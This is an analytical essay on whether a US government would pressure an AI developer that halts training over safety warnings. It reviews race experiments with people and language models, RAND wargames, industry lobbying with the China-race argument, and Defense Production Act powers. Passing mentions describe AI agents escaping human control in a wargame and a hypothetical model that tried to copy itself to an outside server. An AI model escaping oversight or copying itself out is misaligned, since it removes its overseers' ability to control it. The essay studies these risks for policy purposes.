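The rules could also explain why laggards take risks, because only players who win or tie can suffer a setback. A player who expects to lose therefore earns an extra 1.4 points per round by choosing Unsafe and risks nothing. Suppose the maximum risk is 90 per cent and the opponent chooses Unsafe in all nine rounds. A player who does the same ties and averages 7 points. A player who chooses Safe once loses the race but is certain to keep 16.6 points. Fernández Domingos and Han interpret the laggards' behaviour as fear of falling behind, but players could also act this way because they had calculated their likely payoffs.

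The experiment also had no group that developed the technology without a rival, so it can show how people behaved while competing but not whether competition made them less safe.

Fernández Domingos and Han also built an evolutionary model, in which players tend to imitate strategies that earn more. The model fits the data best when earnings have very little influence on which strategies spread and chance has a large influence. This weakens it as evidence that the incentives of the race explain what people did.

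Earlier experiments give some support to the idea that competitors take more risk when they fall behind. Fernández Domingos and Han note that participants in tournament experiments often took greater risks when they were unlikely to win or when the winner took most of the prize, though the effect varied with the rules and with earlier results. Their own experiment adds little to that evidence, but it adds more to the evidence that people copy each other, which experiments on repeated prisoner's dilemmas had already found.

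Copying can help or hinder a halt. Players were more likely to choose Safe after their opponent did, which suggests that restraint can spread when rivals can see it. But players saw their opponent's choice after every round, whereas a government may wait months to learn whether a foreign laboratory has really stopped.

The players were online volunteers with an average age of 28, recruited through the platform Prolific. They received £2 for about 20 minutes' work and could earn up to £5 more. The Future of Life Institute gave Han a grant for research on safe behaviour in an AI race.

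### Language models in the same race

Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) gave the same game to language models in *Humans Are More Diverse*. Fernández Domingos and Han are among the co-authors, so the study extends their earlier work and is not an independent check.

The models differed widely in how often they chose Unsafe. Over the first five rounds, the rate was 17 per cent for GPT-5-nano, 33 per cent for Claude Opus 5 and 83 per cent for Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, compared with 56 per cent for people. GPT-5.4-nano came close to the human average at 54 per cent, but its choices were hard to predict from the state of the race. The opponent's last move, the best predictor of people's choices, was a weak predictor of GPT-5.4-nano's.

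The human players' sequences of play fell into eleven common patterns, while those from Claude Opus 5 fell into only two of them. An average is therefore a poor guide to what a particular competitor will do, and people vary more than any one model does.

Pham and colleagues also recalculated the human coefficients and matched the originals to within 0.002. This shows that the original calculations were sound, but it does not show that new players would behave the same way, because the data came from the same players.

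The models are poor substitutes for new players. In the main test of comprehension, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model outside the main comparison, recalled the rules correctly 97 per cent of the time, but worked out how a round changed the state of the race only 22 per cent of the time and the expected earnings only 17 per cent. A model can evidently produce a plausible series of moves without keeping track of the race.

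Instructions could also outweigh every other factor. Describing the company's executive as a lover of risk instead of a very cautious person raised the share of Unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. Among people, appetite for risk, as measured by a gamble, had made no difference. These findings are compatible because the gamble measured a trait people already had, while the description served as an instruction to the model on how to play.

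The races with three to five models show how hard it is to tell whether position affects risk-taking or risk-taking affects position. With no description of the executive, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe in 20 per cent of decisions when it was leading and 33 per cent when it was last, which is consistent with a fear of falling behind. With a risk-loving executive, it chose Unsafe more often when leading (63 per cent) than when last (50 per cent). Pham and colleagues suspect that this happened because copies that often chose Unsafe moved into the lead by doing so. The human data are also open to this problem.

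### When players take the part of governments

These experiments include companies but no government. In simulation exercises, often called wargames, people play officials and argue about what a state should do. In Intelligence Rising, for example, teams play the United States, China and AI developers such as Alphabet, Microsoft and Baidu.

TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks* describes a session in Paris with 12 former officials, academics and AI researchers. Within about an hour, the American team decided to block all chip exports to China. The moderator told the players that this made a Chinese invasion of Taiwan more likely. A government can try to hold back a rival in this way whether or not its own companies want to continue. One session cannot show how often players take over a company or force it to continue.

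Exercises reported by the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, come closer to the question. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) summarises six runs of the same crisis, in which players advised the president at a simulated national security meeting. They first learned from intelligence reports that China had decided to spend $200 billion on reaching AGI within 12 months. They then learned that a leading American company claimed to have reached AGI and wanted direct government support.

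Players who worried more about falling behind China than about threats to humanity recommended speeding up American progress or hindering China's. Those who cared more about safety were willing to give up some of the American advantage to reach an understanding with Beijing.

As securitisation theory would predict, players who expected the first country with AGI to gain a lasting advantage wanted a more aggressive response, one that would have required the government to bypass its normal procedures.

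Many of the measures players favoured were rewards. They often recommended capital investment and looser energy regulation, and also considered giving companies access to sensitive or classified data. But the company in the scenario wanted to continue and was asking for help, so nobody had to decide whether to override a company that wanted to stop. Predd and colleagues summarise the arguments that divided the players but do not report how many players or groups chose each course, so it is unclear which side usually prevailed.

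*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of another RAND exercise, in which a huge cyberattack hit the United States and nobody knew who was responsible. A week later in the game, investigators traced it to AI agents that had escaped human control.

Players wanted incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or a rogue AI. After an ambiguous warning sign, officials who blame a foreign power would therefore have a reason to strengthen their own AI companies, while those who blame the technology would have a reason to shut systems down. The players did want a plan for finding compromised systems and switching them off once a disaster was under way, but stopping a company's training run because of a worrying test would mean acting much earlier and on weaker evidence.

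Both exercises showed how much officials would depend on the companies. In the first, players had to judge whether the company's claim to have reached AGI was true. In the second, many players pointed out that most AI expertise is in the private sector and that the government might need the laboratories' help to understand a dangerous model. This dependence could help a company that wants to stop, since officials who cannot assess a warning sign may defer to its engineers. But they may just as easily turn to a competitor that says the danger is exaggerated.

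### How experts rank competition among AI risks

In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts how dangerous they thought 24 risks, including racing, were over five years. The survey, conducted in late 2025, used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and may then revise their answers.

Competitive dynamics scored 3.49 on a severity scale from 1 to 5, level with dangerous AI capabilities and with weapons and cyberattacks at the top of the list. On average, experts gave competitive dynamics a 16.6 per cent chance of causing catastrophic harm by 2030 if companies and governments carried on as usual, compared with about 21 per cent for each of the other two risks.

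"Catastrophic" here includes more than a million deaths or financial losses above $100 billion, so the figure is not an estimate of human extinction, or even of loss of control.

Competition ranked lower when all the experts picked the three risks that worried them most. It did not make the top five, which weapons and cyberattacks led with 27 per cent. This may be partly because experts rated severity only for risks they knew well, while everyone answered the question about their greatest worries. Specialists in competition may take it more seriously than their colleagues do, whether or not they have good reason to. Many of the panellists co-authored the study, as did Han.

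The experts thought that pragmatic, cost-effective precautions would cut the chance of catastrophe from competition by ten percentage points, to 7 per cent. This fall equals the one for dangerous capabilities and is among the largest in the study. Saeri and colleagues caution that it may mean experts find the problem tractable, or only that the estimate started higher and had further to fall.

The lower figure assumes that governments as well as companies try to reduce the risks. For a company under state pressure, that assumption matters more than the figure's size. The experts also held governments and other governance bodies highly responsible for addressing most risks, alongside the developers of general-purpose AI. But the study's definition of competitive dynamics combines races between companies with races between states, so the answers cannot show how much of the danger would come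 from a government that encourages its own companies to race.

### From a player to a cabinet

No player in the experiment or in RAND's two exercises has to decide whether to pressure a company that wants to pause, which is the choice that matters most here. In the experiment, a company decides for itself and no official can object. In *Two Moonshots*, officials deal with a company that is eager to continue. A closer test would give the same players a company that has found a warning sign and wants to pause, and tell some groups that China is ahead and others that it is behind.

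The harm would also differ. A setback in the experiment costs one player a few pounds and the opponent nothing. If a powerful model escaped, it would harm many people who had no part in the decision. That could make a cabinet more cautious than a volunteer playing for £2. But a minister who expects voters to punish a visible defeat by China might take more risk than the volunteer. None of these studies can show which effect is stronger.

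RAND's exercises simulate the setting more realistically than the work of government. Smith and colleagues used groups of 10 to 16 people, who met for two hours without preparation and did not have to imitate any real official. A cabinet would have lawyers, intelligence analysts and rival departments, and could call in the company's chief executive. Its members would have careers to protect and would have to live with the outcome.

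Rich Girven, a co-author of one report in the series, calls RAND's exercises "a growing empirical base" for understanding how people make decisions about AGI. For now, the exercises are better at revealing what officials might argue about than at measuring how often each side would win. Smith and colleagues designed theirs to identify the information, capabilities and plans a government would need, and left comparisons across many runs to later work.

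Measuring how often a government would press on would take many runs of an exercise, because each group makes only one recommendation. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) describes ten runs of an exercise about an AI-designed virus, with 119 participants, including senior officials. If ten groups of that size considered a company's request to pause and seven told it to continue, the true rate among such groups could plausibly be anywhere from about 35 to 93 per cent.

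## Who argues that the country must not fall behind?

The players in RAND's exercises learned of Chinese progress from invented intelligence reports, but real officials also hear about it from companies that want contracts, permits or fewer rules. *When the Chips Are Down*, by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, Yi-Ling Liu, Coleman Snell and Shakeel Hashim, examines how technology companies have used the race narrative. Rendall and colleagues cite it as an unpublished paper dated 28 April 2026. Liu, a journalist, drew on it the next month for Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, which details who made the argument and what they wanted.

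The team was not neutral. Ó hÉigeartaigh had already called the race for a decisive strategic advantage a "dangerous fiction". Hashim edits Transformer. Its main funder, Coefficient Giving, also funded two research centres that Liu credits with shaping President Joe Biden's chip policy. Liu discloses the funding, and most of the evidence is public statements that anyone can check.

### From a Chinese plan to an American slogan

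Liu dates the American fear of losing an AI race to 2017, when China's State Council set the goal of making the country a world leader in AI by 2030. The consultancy Booz Allen and the think tank CSIS responded with a sponsored article in The Atlantic, which described a contest at least as consequential as the space race. According to the New Yorker, Sam Altman of OpenAI told American intelligence officials that year that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that his company needed billions in public money to keep pace. One official later concluded that this was just a sales pitch, and Altman's attempt to make the race a security issue failed.

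In 2021 the National Security Commission on AI, chaired by former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, called for a fivefold increase in Pentagon spending on AI and tighter controls on exports of chipmaking equipment. The Biden administration restricted China's access to advanced chips in October 2022. Citing WIRED, Liu traces the controls to a handful of people with ties to CSET and the White House science office, one of whom had also worked at the commission.

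After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, some of these officials came to believe that AGI was close, that it would arrive suddenly and that whoever built it first would dominate for good. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025) calls this the "dominance doctrine". According to the doctrine, AI that can do AI research would widen the leader's advantage until nobody could catch up. The leader would then develop weapons that neutralise its rivals' defences, and use or threaten to use them to shut down every other AI programme.

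The doctrine also assumes that the leader can control its own system. A warning sign found by the company's testers is evidence against that assumption, so it weakens the case of an official who cites the doctrine to oppose a halt.

Some people have also used the doctrine to raise money. Amadori and colleagues quote a pitch deck in which Anthropic told investors that the companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up". Leopold Aschenbrenner, who argued in 2024 that the free world's survival was at stake, launched a hedge fund shortly afterwards. Liu puts the fund at more than $1.5 billion, invested mostly in energy companies, chips and data centres. Investors can profit from spreading such predictions even if they sincerely believe them.

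By the end of 2024, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, had recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI, as Rendall and colleagues note. The day after Donald Trump's inauguration in January 2025, Alexandr Wang, then chief executive of the data company Scale AI, ran a full-page advertisement in The Washington Post telling the president that America "Must Win the AI War".

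### One premise, many requests

"Attach the word China to anything and you can get it done," Samm Sacks of the think tank New America told Liu. The range of requests shows that people do invoke China for many purposes, though not that it gets them what they want. These examples come from Transformer and from *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025), a law article on how governments and companies use the race to oppose regulation.

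| What they wanted | Who wanted it | How the race supported it |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook left in one piece | Mark Zuckerberg, in notes for his Senate testimony in 2018 | A break-up would strengthen Chinese companies |
| More military spending on AI | Palantir and Scale AI | Adversaries would otherwise control the technology |
| Tighter limits on chip sales to China | Anthropic | China could overtake the United States economically and militarily |
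| Looser limits on chip sales | Nvidia | America wins by sharing its technology with the world |
| Relief from state AI laws | OpenAI and Google | Differing state rules would hold back American innovation |
| Freedom to train on copyrighted work | OpenAI | American AI must prevail over China's |
| More energy for data centres | Anthropic | Developers might otherwise have to move abroad |

The two requests about chips contradict each other. Axios' *Race with China divides AI leaders, policymakers* (2025) describes the same disagreement at a public event, where Dario Amodei of Anthropic called selling the chips to China "mortgaging our future as a country". Lisa Su, chief executive of the chipmaker AMD, agreed that the most advanced chips should stay under control but saw an opportunity to spread American technology. The Trump administration was then moving ahead with plans to let AMD and Nvidia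 sell some chips to China, with the government taking 15 per cent of the revenue.

This quarrel reflects two ideas of what winning means. Biden's officials feared that China would reach AGI first. Several of Trump's advisers doubt that AGI is near, and David Sacks has defined victory as a world that runs on American technology.

Officials who want American products in every market may tolerate a company's short pause in training but object if it withholds a release, because the delay gives customers time to choose a Chinese model.

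Lobbyists have not always got what they wanted. In 2024 a website funded by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz warned that SB 1047, a Californian bill requiring safety tests for powerful models, would "let China take the lead on AI". Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, although he said he objected because it singled out models by size and cost rather than by use. The following year the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state AI regulation. Supporters of the ban warned of losing the race to China, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it.

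The Pentagon's budget request for AI rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024. Scale AI won a deal worth $249 million in 2022, and Palantir won contracts worth up to $10 billion. The timing fits Liu's account, but AI also became much more useful in those years, and the Pentagon might have bought it without any talk of China.

### Does speed buy security?

Gilad Abiri, who teaches law at Peking University, calls the bargain behind many of these requests the "Regulation Sacrifice". A country gives up safety rules now to gain a lead, expecting to impose rules later from a position of strength. He accepts that AI creates real national security problems but argues that the bargain depends on three assumptions: that a lead will last, that rules would greatly slow companies down, and that moving faster makes a country safer.

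He argues that a lead would not last, noting that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from nine to two per cent in thirteen months. If an advantage disappears so quickly, it is not worth giving up permanent safeguards for. But an official could use the same figures to argue against a halt, since two months matter more to a country with a narrow lead than to one that is years ahead. A gap on performance tests is also weak evidence of which country could turn its models into military power.

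To assess how rules affect competitiveness, Abiri relies partly on research into environmental regulation, including a 2017 review that found generally small effects. This is reasonable evidence about disclosure rules or required tests, which a company can follow while it keeps working, but much weaker evidence about a halt.

His argument about safety applies better here. He says competition gives developers an incentive to deploy systems they cannot control, and deregulation removes the tools for preventing this. If the model in the California case really might escape, finishing it sooner would not make the United States more secure.

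### One sentence from a Senate witness

Between 2023 and 2024, a Senate Judiciary subcommittee held six hearings on overseeing AI. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (Leach, 2026) analyses the 15 hours of testimony and identifies three recurring ideas: that AI will bring enormous benefits, that nobody can stop it, and that American companies are building it in the national interest. Leach calls the last idea "AI nationalism", using Hogarth's term more broadly than he did.

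William Dally, Nvidia's chief scientist, told senators to balance worries about national security and abuse of the technology against "preserving the U.S. lead in this technology area". This concern counts against a proposed rule only if the United States has a lead, the rule would reduce it, and the loss would be serious enough to justify accepting more abuse or a greater security risk.

Dally assumes the country has a lead but doesn't estimate how much of it a delay would use up or what the country would lose as a result. The same argument could therefore be made against a licensing law, a safety test or a two-month pause, and it would sound equally strong each time. An official deciding whether the California company should pause for two months would need both estimates.

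Dally treated national security as a reason for caution and the American lead as a reason for speed. In its 2025 submission to the White House, OpenAI cited national security as a reason for speed, warning that state rules might undermine that security. Both positions can be sincere, because a powerful model that can be used as a weapon against an enemy can also endanger its owner.

In another passage, Dally said that the "AI genie is already out of the bottle" and that anyone could send AI software around the world at the press of a button. Leach sees a contradiction in the industry's description of AI as unstoppable yet so fragile that regulation would stall it. Both claims can be true if AI is bound to be developed somewhere but regulation determines where. Dally's two statements are harder to reconcile, because a lead in software that anyone can send anywhere will not last. Nvidia could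 answer that the lead that matters is in chips.

Rijul Gupta, the head of the company DeepMedia, made a different version of the argument when he warned the senators against "the Chinese model approach". He said the American government should not imitate China's state-driven regulation. He took the comparison from a book by the law professor Anu Bradford, who has herself published an article calling the choice between digital regulation and innovation a false one.

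Some senators also raised foreign competition. Chris Coons, a Democrat, worried about how to promote AI that strengthens democracy and open markets when China wanted AI to reinforce Communist Party values. The subcommittee's chairman, Richard Blumenthal, did not think a pause would happen, but his reason was that companies were in a gold rush, not that a foreign rival might get ahead.

Leach gives representative quotations without counting how often each idea came up, so her study cannot show that nationalism mattered more than greed or optimism. Some of her details are also unreliable. She places Dally's sentence in the first hearing, but her appendix lists him at the third, and she counts 16 participants in one passage and 21 in another. By the smaller count, ten of the 16 represented the technology industry.

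### The case that the rivalry is real

People with no AI company to promote also believe that the United States must stay ahead. In his farewell address in January 2025, Biden said that America, not China, must lead the development of AI, and warned that AI could create new threats without safeguards. His administration had combined export controls with an executive order on AI safety, which Trump revoked on his first day back in office. Both presidents accepted that there was a race but disagreed about what it required at home.

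Those who warned against falling behind had reasons to take China seriously. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026) attributes China's rise to a national effort that combines state-backed industrial policy, strong technology firms, a large scientific workforce and a vast domestic market. The Chinese company DeepSeek built competitive models, V3 and R1, despite American export limits, using H800 chips that Nvidia had designed to comply with those limits.

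Chinese officials also expect AI to matter in war. In July 2023 Ambassador Zhang Jun told the United Nations Security Council that military AI might greatly change how states fight, though he urged them not to use it to seek military hegemony.

Anthropic makes the political case in *2028* (2026), arguing that authoritarian governments will soon be able to use AI to repress their citizens on an unprecedented scale, and perhaps to alter the balance of power between nations. This is the strongest form of the argument because much of it does not depend on AGI or a sudden takeover. A government could use fairly ordinary AI to monitor dissidents, and could sell the same tools to others.

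Liu's main reply is that China's leaders are not trying to win the race that Americans describe. The AI+ Initiative, China's most comprehensive plan for the technology, does not mention AGI, and Chinese developers spend far less than American ones. Liu compares the roughly $2 billion the Chinese developer Zhipu raised with the $13 billion Microsoft put into OpenAI. This comparison leaves out Chinese state spending and covers only one developer in each country, but it is still more informative than Wang's claim to Congress that China was outspending the United States on AI three to one. Liu quotes that claim without a source for the figure.

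Several analysts take a view between these positions. Alvin Graylin of the Asia Society, in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, accepts that the competition is real but questions whether the first country to reach AGI would gain a permanent advantage. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, treats China's pursuit of AGI as an open question and recommends preparing to compete while cooperating where possible. The historian Niall Ferguson, in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security* (2026), has no doubt that the superpowers are racing and is troubled that only money and physical limits constrain them.

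Critics also worry that the narrative of an "AI cold war" encourages the militarisation it describes, an objection He and Heeks report in their 2025 review of writing on the subject. Samm Sacks saw a small instance of this at a meeting in Shanghai in the summer of 2025, just after the White House published its AI Action Plan. A Chinese participant said the plan's opening line about global dominance made it very hard for people in China to argue for safety guardrails.

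If the rivalry is real, the United States has good reason to protect its laboratories from spies and perhaps to restrict chip sales, but that does not mean a particular company cannot pause.

### When the champion wants to slow down

Companies began by asking the government to see them as national assets. In his 2018 notes, Zuckerberg described American technology firms as a "key asset for America". In August 2026 he was still recommending "actions that accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals", as quoted by Rendall and colleagues. Google had declined to renew a Pentagon contract in 2018, but in early 2025 it dropped its pledge not to use AI for weapons and declared that democracies should lead in AI.

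National champion status becomes a disadvantage when a company changes its mind. In July 2023 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the Senate that AI posed grave threats to national security within two to three years. He also argued that an American pause would only hand power to "adversaries who do not share our values". In March 2025 Anthropic told the White House that it supported strengthening "America's dominance" in AI, and in May 2026 it called staying ahead of the Chinese Communist Party essential. By September 2026 Amodei was calling for the industry to slow its pace.

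Amodei's positions may be consistent. In 2023 he objected to the United States pausing alone, and in January 2026 he said he would prefer a pause that every competitor joined. Someone may also want to deny chips to China to lengthen the American lead, so that American developers have time to slow down. But officials can quote the warning about adversaries and leave out the conditions. A company that has told the government for years that every month counts will struggle to justify a two-month delay.

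People who argue that the country must not fall behind may also treat caution as disloyalty. When Senator Bernie Sanders appeared on a panel with two Chinese scientists in 2026 and called for international cooperation on AI, conservatives accused him of "schmoozing" with Chinese officials. Doug Kelly, head of the Meta-funded advocacy group American Edge Project, claimed that Chinese propaganda was trying to convince Americans to stop building data centres, and that lawmakers like Sanders were "walking right into it".

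### What voters hear

Part of this campaign has targeted the public. The American Edge Project ran advertisements on Facebook and television in 2025 urging Americans to protect their country's "competitive edge" in AI. That August, Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's Greg Brockman launched Leading the Future, a political fund that raised more than $100 million to support candidates who favour the industry. It opposes policies it believes would help China gain AI supremacy.

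These sums show what the companies think is worth paying for, but not whether voters are convinced. The Future of Life Institute's poll on superintelligence suggests considerable support for caution. But people can favour caution and also want the United States to stay ahead of China, and a question about safety alone cannot show which they would put first if the two conflicted.

According to Responsible Statecraft, Marc Andreessen, the investor who co-founded Andreessen Horowitz, has said that policymakers in Washington start out in favour of regulating AI but begin talking about beating the Chinese once he mentions China. His account may be accurate, but he chose whom to talk to, he wanted them to change their minds, and some may have been polite to a powerful investor.

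A survey experiment avoids these problems by randomly choosing who reads about China. Half the participants might read that a company has found signs of danger in its most advanced model and wants to pause for two months. The other half would read the same text plus a sentence about a Chinese competitor that is three months behind and will not pause. Any clear difference in support for the pause would be due to that sentence. With 1,000 people in each half, the experiment could reliably detect a shift of about six percentage points, enough to matter to a president in a close election.

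## What means does a government have to keep a developer working?

If the California company's chief executive refuses to cut her two-month pause short, officials in Washington might try to force her. No American statute requires a company to keep training an AI model, so they would have to rely on laws that Congress wrote to deal with steel, ammunition and foreign spies.

### Orders under the Defense Production Act

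The most obvious candidate is the Defense Production Act, which President Harry Truman signed in 1950 to secure supplies for the Korean War. Later presidents used it to get Covid-19 supplies and baby formula, and to keep gas and electricity flowing to California, according to AP's *What to know about Defense Protection Act and the Pentagon’s Anthropic ultimatum* (2026).

The government can issue a *priority order*, which requires a company to accept a contract and fill it ahead of other work. It can also issue an *allocation*, which directs materials, services and facilities to particular uses. The Federal Emergency Management Agency did this in April 2020 to keep masks and gloves in the country. Anyone who wilfully disobeys either can be fined up to $10,000, imprisoned for up to a year, or both.

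An order for a finished model would be fairly ordinary if the company already sells that model, but the government might not get it on the terms it wants. The Commerce Department's rules generally let a supplier turn down a buyer who won't meet its regular terms of sale, and a developer could argue that its usage policy is one of those terms. Joel Dodge, a lawyer at the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, told AP that no government had ever used the Act to compel a product that its maker considered unsafe, or to dictate a company's terms of service.

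The government would have a harder time ordering a model that does not exist yet. Under the same rules, a supplier may refuse an order for something it does not supply, and must refuse one it cannot deliver on time. Nobody at the California company can promise what a half-finished training run will produce. Government lawyers would answer that the Act covers services, that Congress defined these to include work needed to develop critical technology, and that the Commerce Department can override its own rules. They might win, since judges often defer to the president on national security. But there is no clear precedent for using a priority order to compel research, and the company could show the judge its testers' report.

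Officials could avoid that argument by asking for less. A company that stops halfway through training has saved copies of the unfinished model and a data centre full of idle chips. The government could order it to deliver a copy, which is closer to an order for goods, and then allocate the chips to another developer. The halt would then fail even if the company never resumed work. The new developer would need the training code and people who understood it. The new developer would also be moving a model that had already tried to copy itself to an outside server.

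The Act appears to be in force in early December 2026, with its main powers due to lapse on the 11th unless Congress renews them. Congress has done so at least 53 times, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense. The Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026) gives the expiry date as 30 September 2026. A draft stopgap funding bill published by the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) moved that date to 11 December, and GovConWire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts* reported in September that the stopgap had become law. Roll Call's *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects* (2026) showed that the administration was still directing money under the Act in October, which suggests that the final law included the extension.

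A lapse in the Defense Production Act would not free a developer completely. Haynes Boone's *Defense Production Act Lapse Effects on Rated Contracts and Orders* explains that agencies cannot issue new priority contracts during a lapse but can arguably place new orders under those already awarded. A House bill described in the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* would extend the Act for five years.

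### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

In February 2026, the Pentagon threatened to use the Act against Anthropic in a dispute over limits on the military use of finished models. Although Anthropic had not halted training, the case is still the best available evidence of how far Washington will go to coerce an AI company.

Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, gives the fullest account. Defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model, Claude, since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded the company an agreement worth up to $200 million. That autumn the Pentagon told Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans. It argued that Claude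 could not yet carry out autonomous warfare reliably, and that existing law did not account for the surveillance AI makes possible.

On 24 February Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, until 5 p.m. on the 27th to agree. If Amodei refused, Hegseth would designate the company a *supply chain risk*, a label meant for suppliers who might sabotage or subvert military systems. Or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel the company to provide Claude without the restrictions. As Lin later pointed out, using the Act would have implied that Anthropic was essential to national security, while the designation treated it as a threat.

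Amodei refused on 26 February. At 3:47 p.m. the next day, before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. He gave departments such as the Pentagon six months to phase it out and threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company was unhelpful in the meantime. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and said that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic.

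The formal letter reached Anthropic on 4 March. That day Under Secretary Emil Michael, who had just written a memorandum calling the company a hostile party, emailed Amodei about a new contract, writing, "I think we are very close here."

The Pentagon had relied on two laws, and Anthropic challenged them in separate courts, with opposite results.

| | Section 3252 of Title 10 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
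|---|---|---|
| Who might cause the harm | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Court | Federal district court in San Francisco | Federal appeals court in Washington (the D.C. Circuit) |
| Ruling | Designation unlawful (27 August 2026) | Designation lawful, by two votes to one (25 September 2026) |
| Main reason | The Pentagon was punishing criticism and had no real evidence of a sabotage risk | The Pentagon reasonably feared that Claude would not perform when needed |

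Lin found that Trump and Hegseth had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against the company for its public statements, and had given it no chance to respond before acting. She also held that Hegseth had no authority to impose a boycott on contractors whose work was unrelated to military systems. Her ruling left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier.

The appeals court reached its result without disputing hers. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the majority thought the 2018 law required no hostile intent, and the dissenting judge disagreed. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes the majority's view that the definition depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". The Pentagon can therefore remove Claude from its systems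 and keep it out of contractors' work for the department, but the ruling does not bar the rest of the government from using it.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). The company argues that the ruling exposes American firms to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Varona, 2026, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse predicted that the full court would probably take the case, because it had reversed rulings in the government's favour in three major cases since 2018 (Morse, 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

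### What the dispute suggests about a halt

Officials can move much faster than judges. Trump's ban came three days after Hegseth's ultimatum. Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government’s Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation* recounts that Lin provisionally blocked the measures on 26 March, 27 days after Hegseth announced them. Her final ruling took six months. If the California company received similar treatment on the first day of its pause, it might have provisional protection within a month, but it might not get a final ruling until four months after the pause ended. The delay also limits the government, which would struggle to win a contested lawsuit over a priority order before the company planned to resume anyway.

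The threatened losses were far larger than the contract. Anthropic estimated that reinstating the measures would cost it 50 to 100 per cent of its revenue from defence contractors and similar clients, and several billion dollars in 2026. The government did not rebut this. Most of the pressure came from frightening other customers, and Lin held that Hegseth had no power to order that part. But a company has to decide whether to yield long before a court rules.

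A designation for halting development would be harder to justify than the one the appeals court upheld. The majority worried that Anthropic might design Claude to refuse tasks the Pentagon needed. A company that stops training its next model does not change the models it has already delivered, and Lin found it undisputed that Anthropic cannot alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon has it. The Pentagon could reply that it depends on regular new versions. If a court accepted that argument, good reasons for stopping would not help the company, because the majority considered motive irrelevant.

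Lin's ruling protects a company's speech more than its conduct. If officials punish a chief executive for announcing that her model is dangerous, she can claim retaliation against her speech. A company that halts quietly and then loses a contract has a weaker claim. But when a company speaks publicly, opponents can also use its warnings against it. *'America First' Think Tank Backs Pentagon In Anthropic Fight* (Foretek, 2026) reports that a group aligned with Trump cited Anthropic's warnings about frontier AI in support of the Pentagon.

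Coercion did not get the Pentagon what it asked for. Anthropic missed the deadline and sued, and the Pentagon did not carry out its threat to use the Defense Production Act. By mid-April, senior White House officials were discussing with Amodei how the government might use the company's new model, Mythos. A developer can bargain when it has something the government badly wants, but its position is weaker if the government wants a model the developer has stopped training.

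### Money, permits and part-ownership

The government can also put pressure on a developer that halts work without ordering it to continue. An investigation by the Federal Trade Commission or a congressional committee takes up lawyers' and managers' time, and the threat of one may be enough to worry investors. The Supreme Court limited such threats in *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024), when it held that officials may not use their power over companies to suppress speech they dislike. That motive is hard to prove, because investigators can usually find a plausible reason to look at a large technology company. Investigators might also regret requesting the company's documents, which would include the testers' reports.

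Permits give officials more influence over a developer's next data centre than over its current training run. Refusing a permit would also reduce the supply of American computing power, which officials want to increase. In November 2026 Trump threatened to penalise firms that build data centres abroad. That could make it more expensive for a developer to move its work out of Washington's reach, but it would not affect a company that kept its data centres in the United States and left them idle. Export controls on models, which restrict who may use them, would hold a developer back further.

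Loans and purchases are more flexible. The Defense Production Act lets the government buy goods in advance and finance new capacity, and Akin's *Presidential Determination Pursuant To Section 303 Of The Defense Production Act* (2026) describes how Trump authorised such support for petroleum production and refining. In *The Defense Production Act* (2026), an essay for the libertarian Cato Institute, Grabow complains that presidents of both parties have used an ever wider definition of national defence to subsidise industries they favour. AI would easily fit that definition. A loan agreement could make a missed training milestone a default, but the developer would have to accept that term beforehand, presumably when a halt seemed unlikely.

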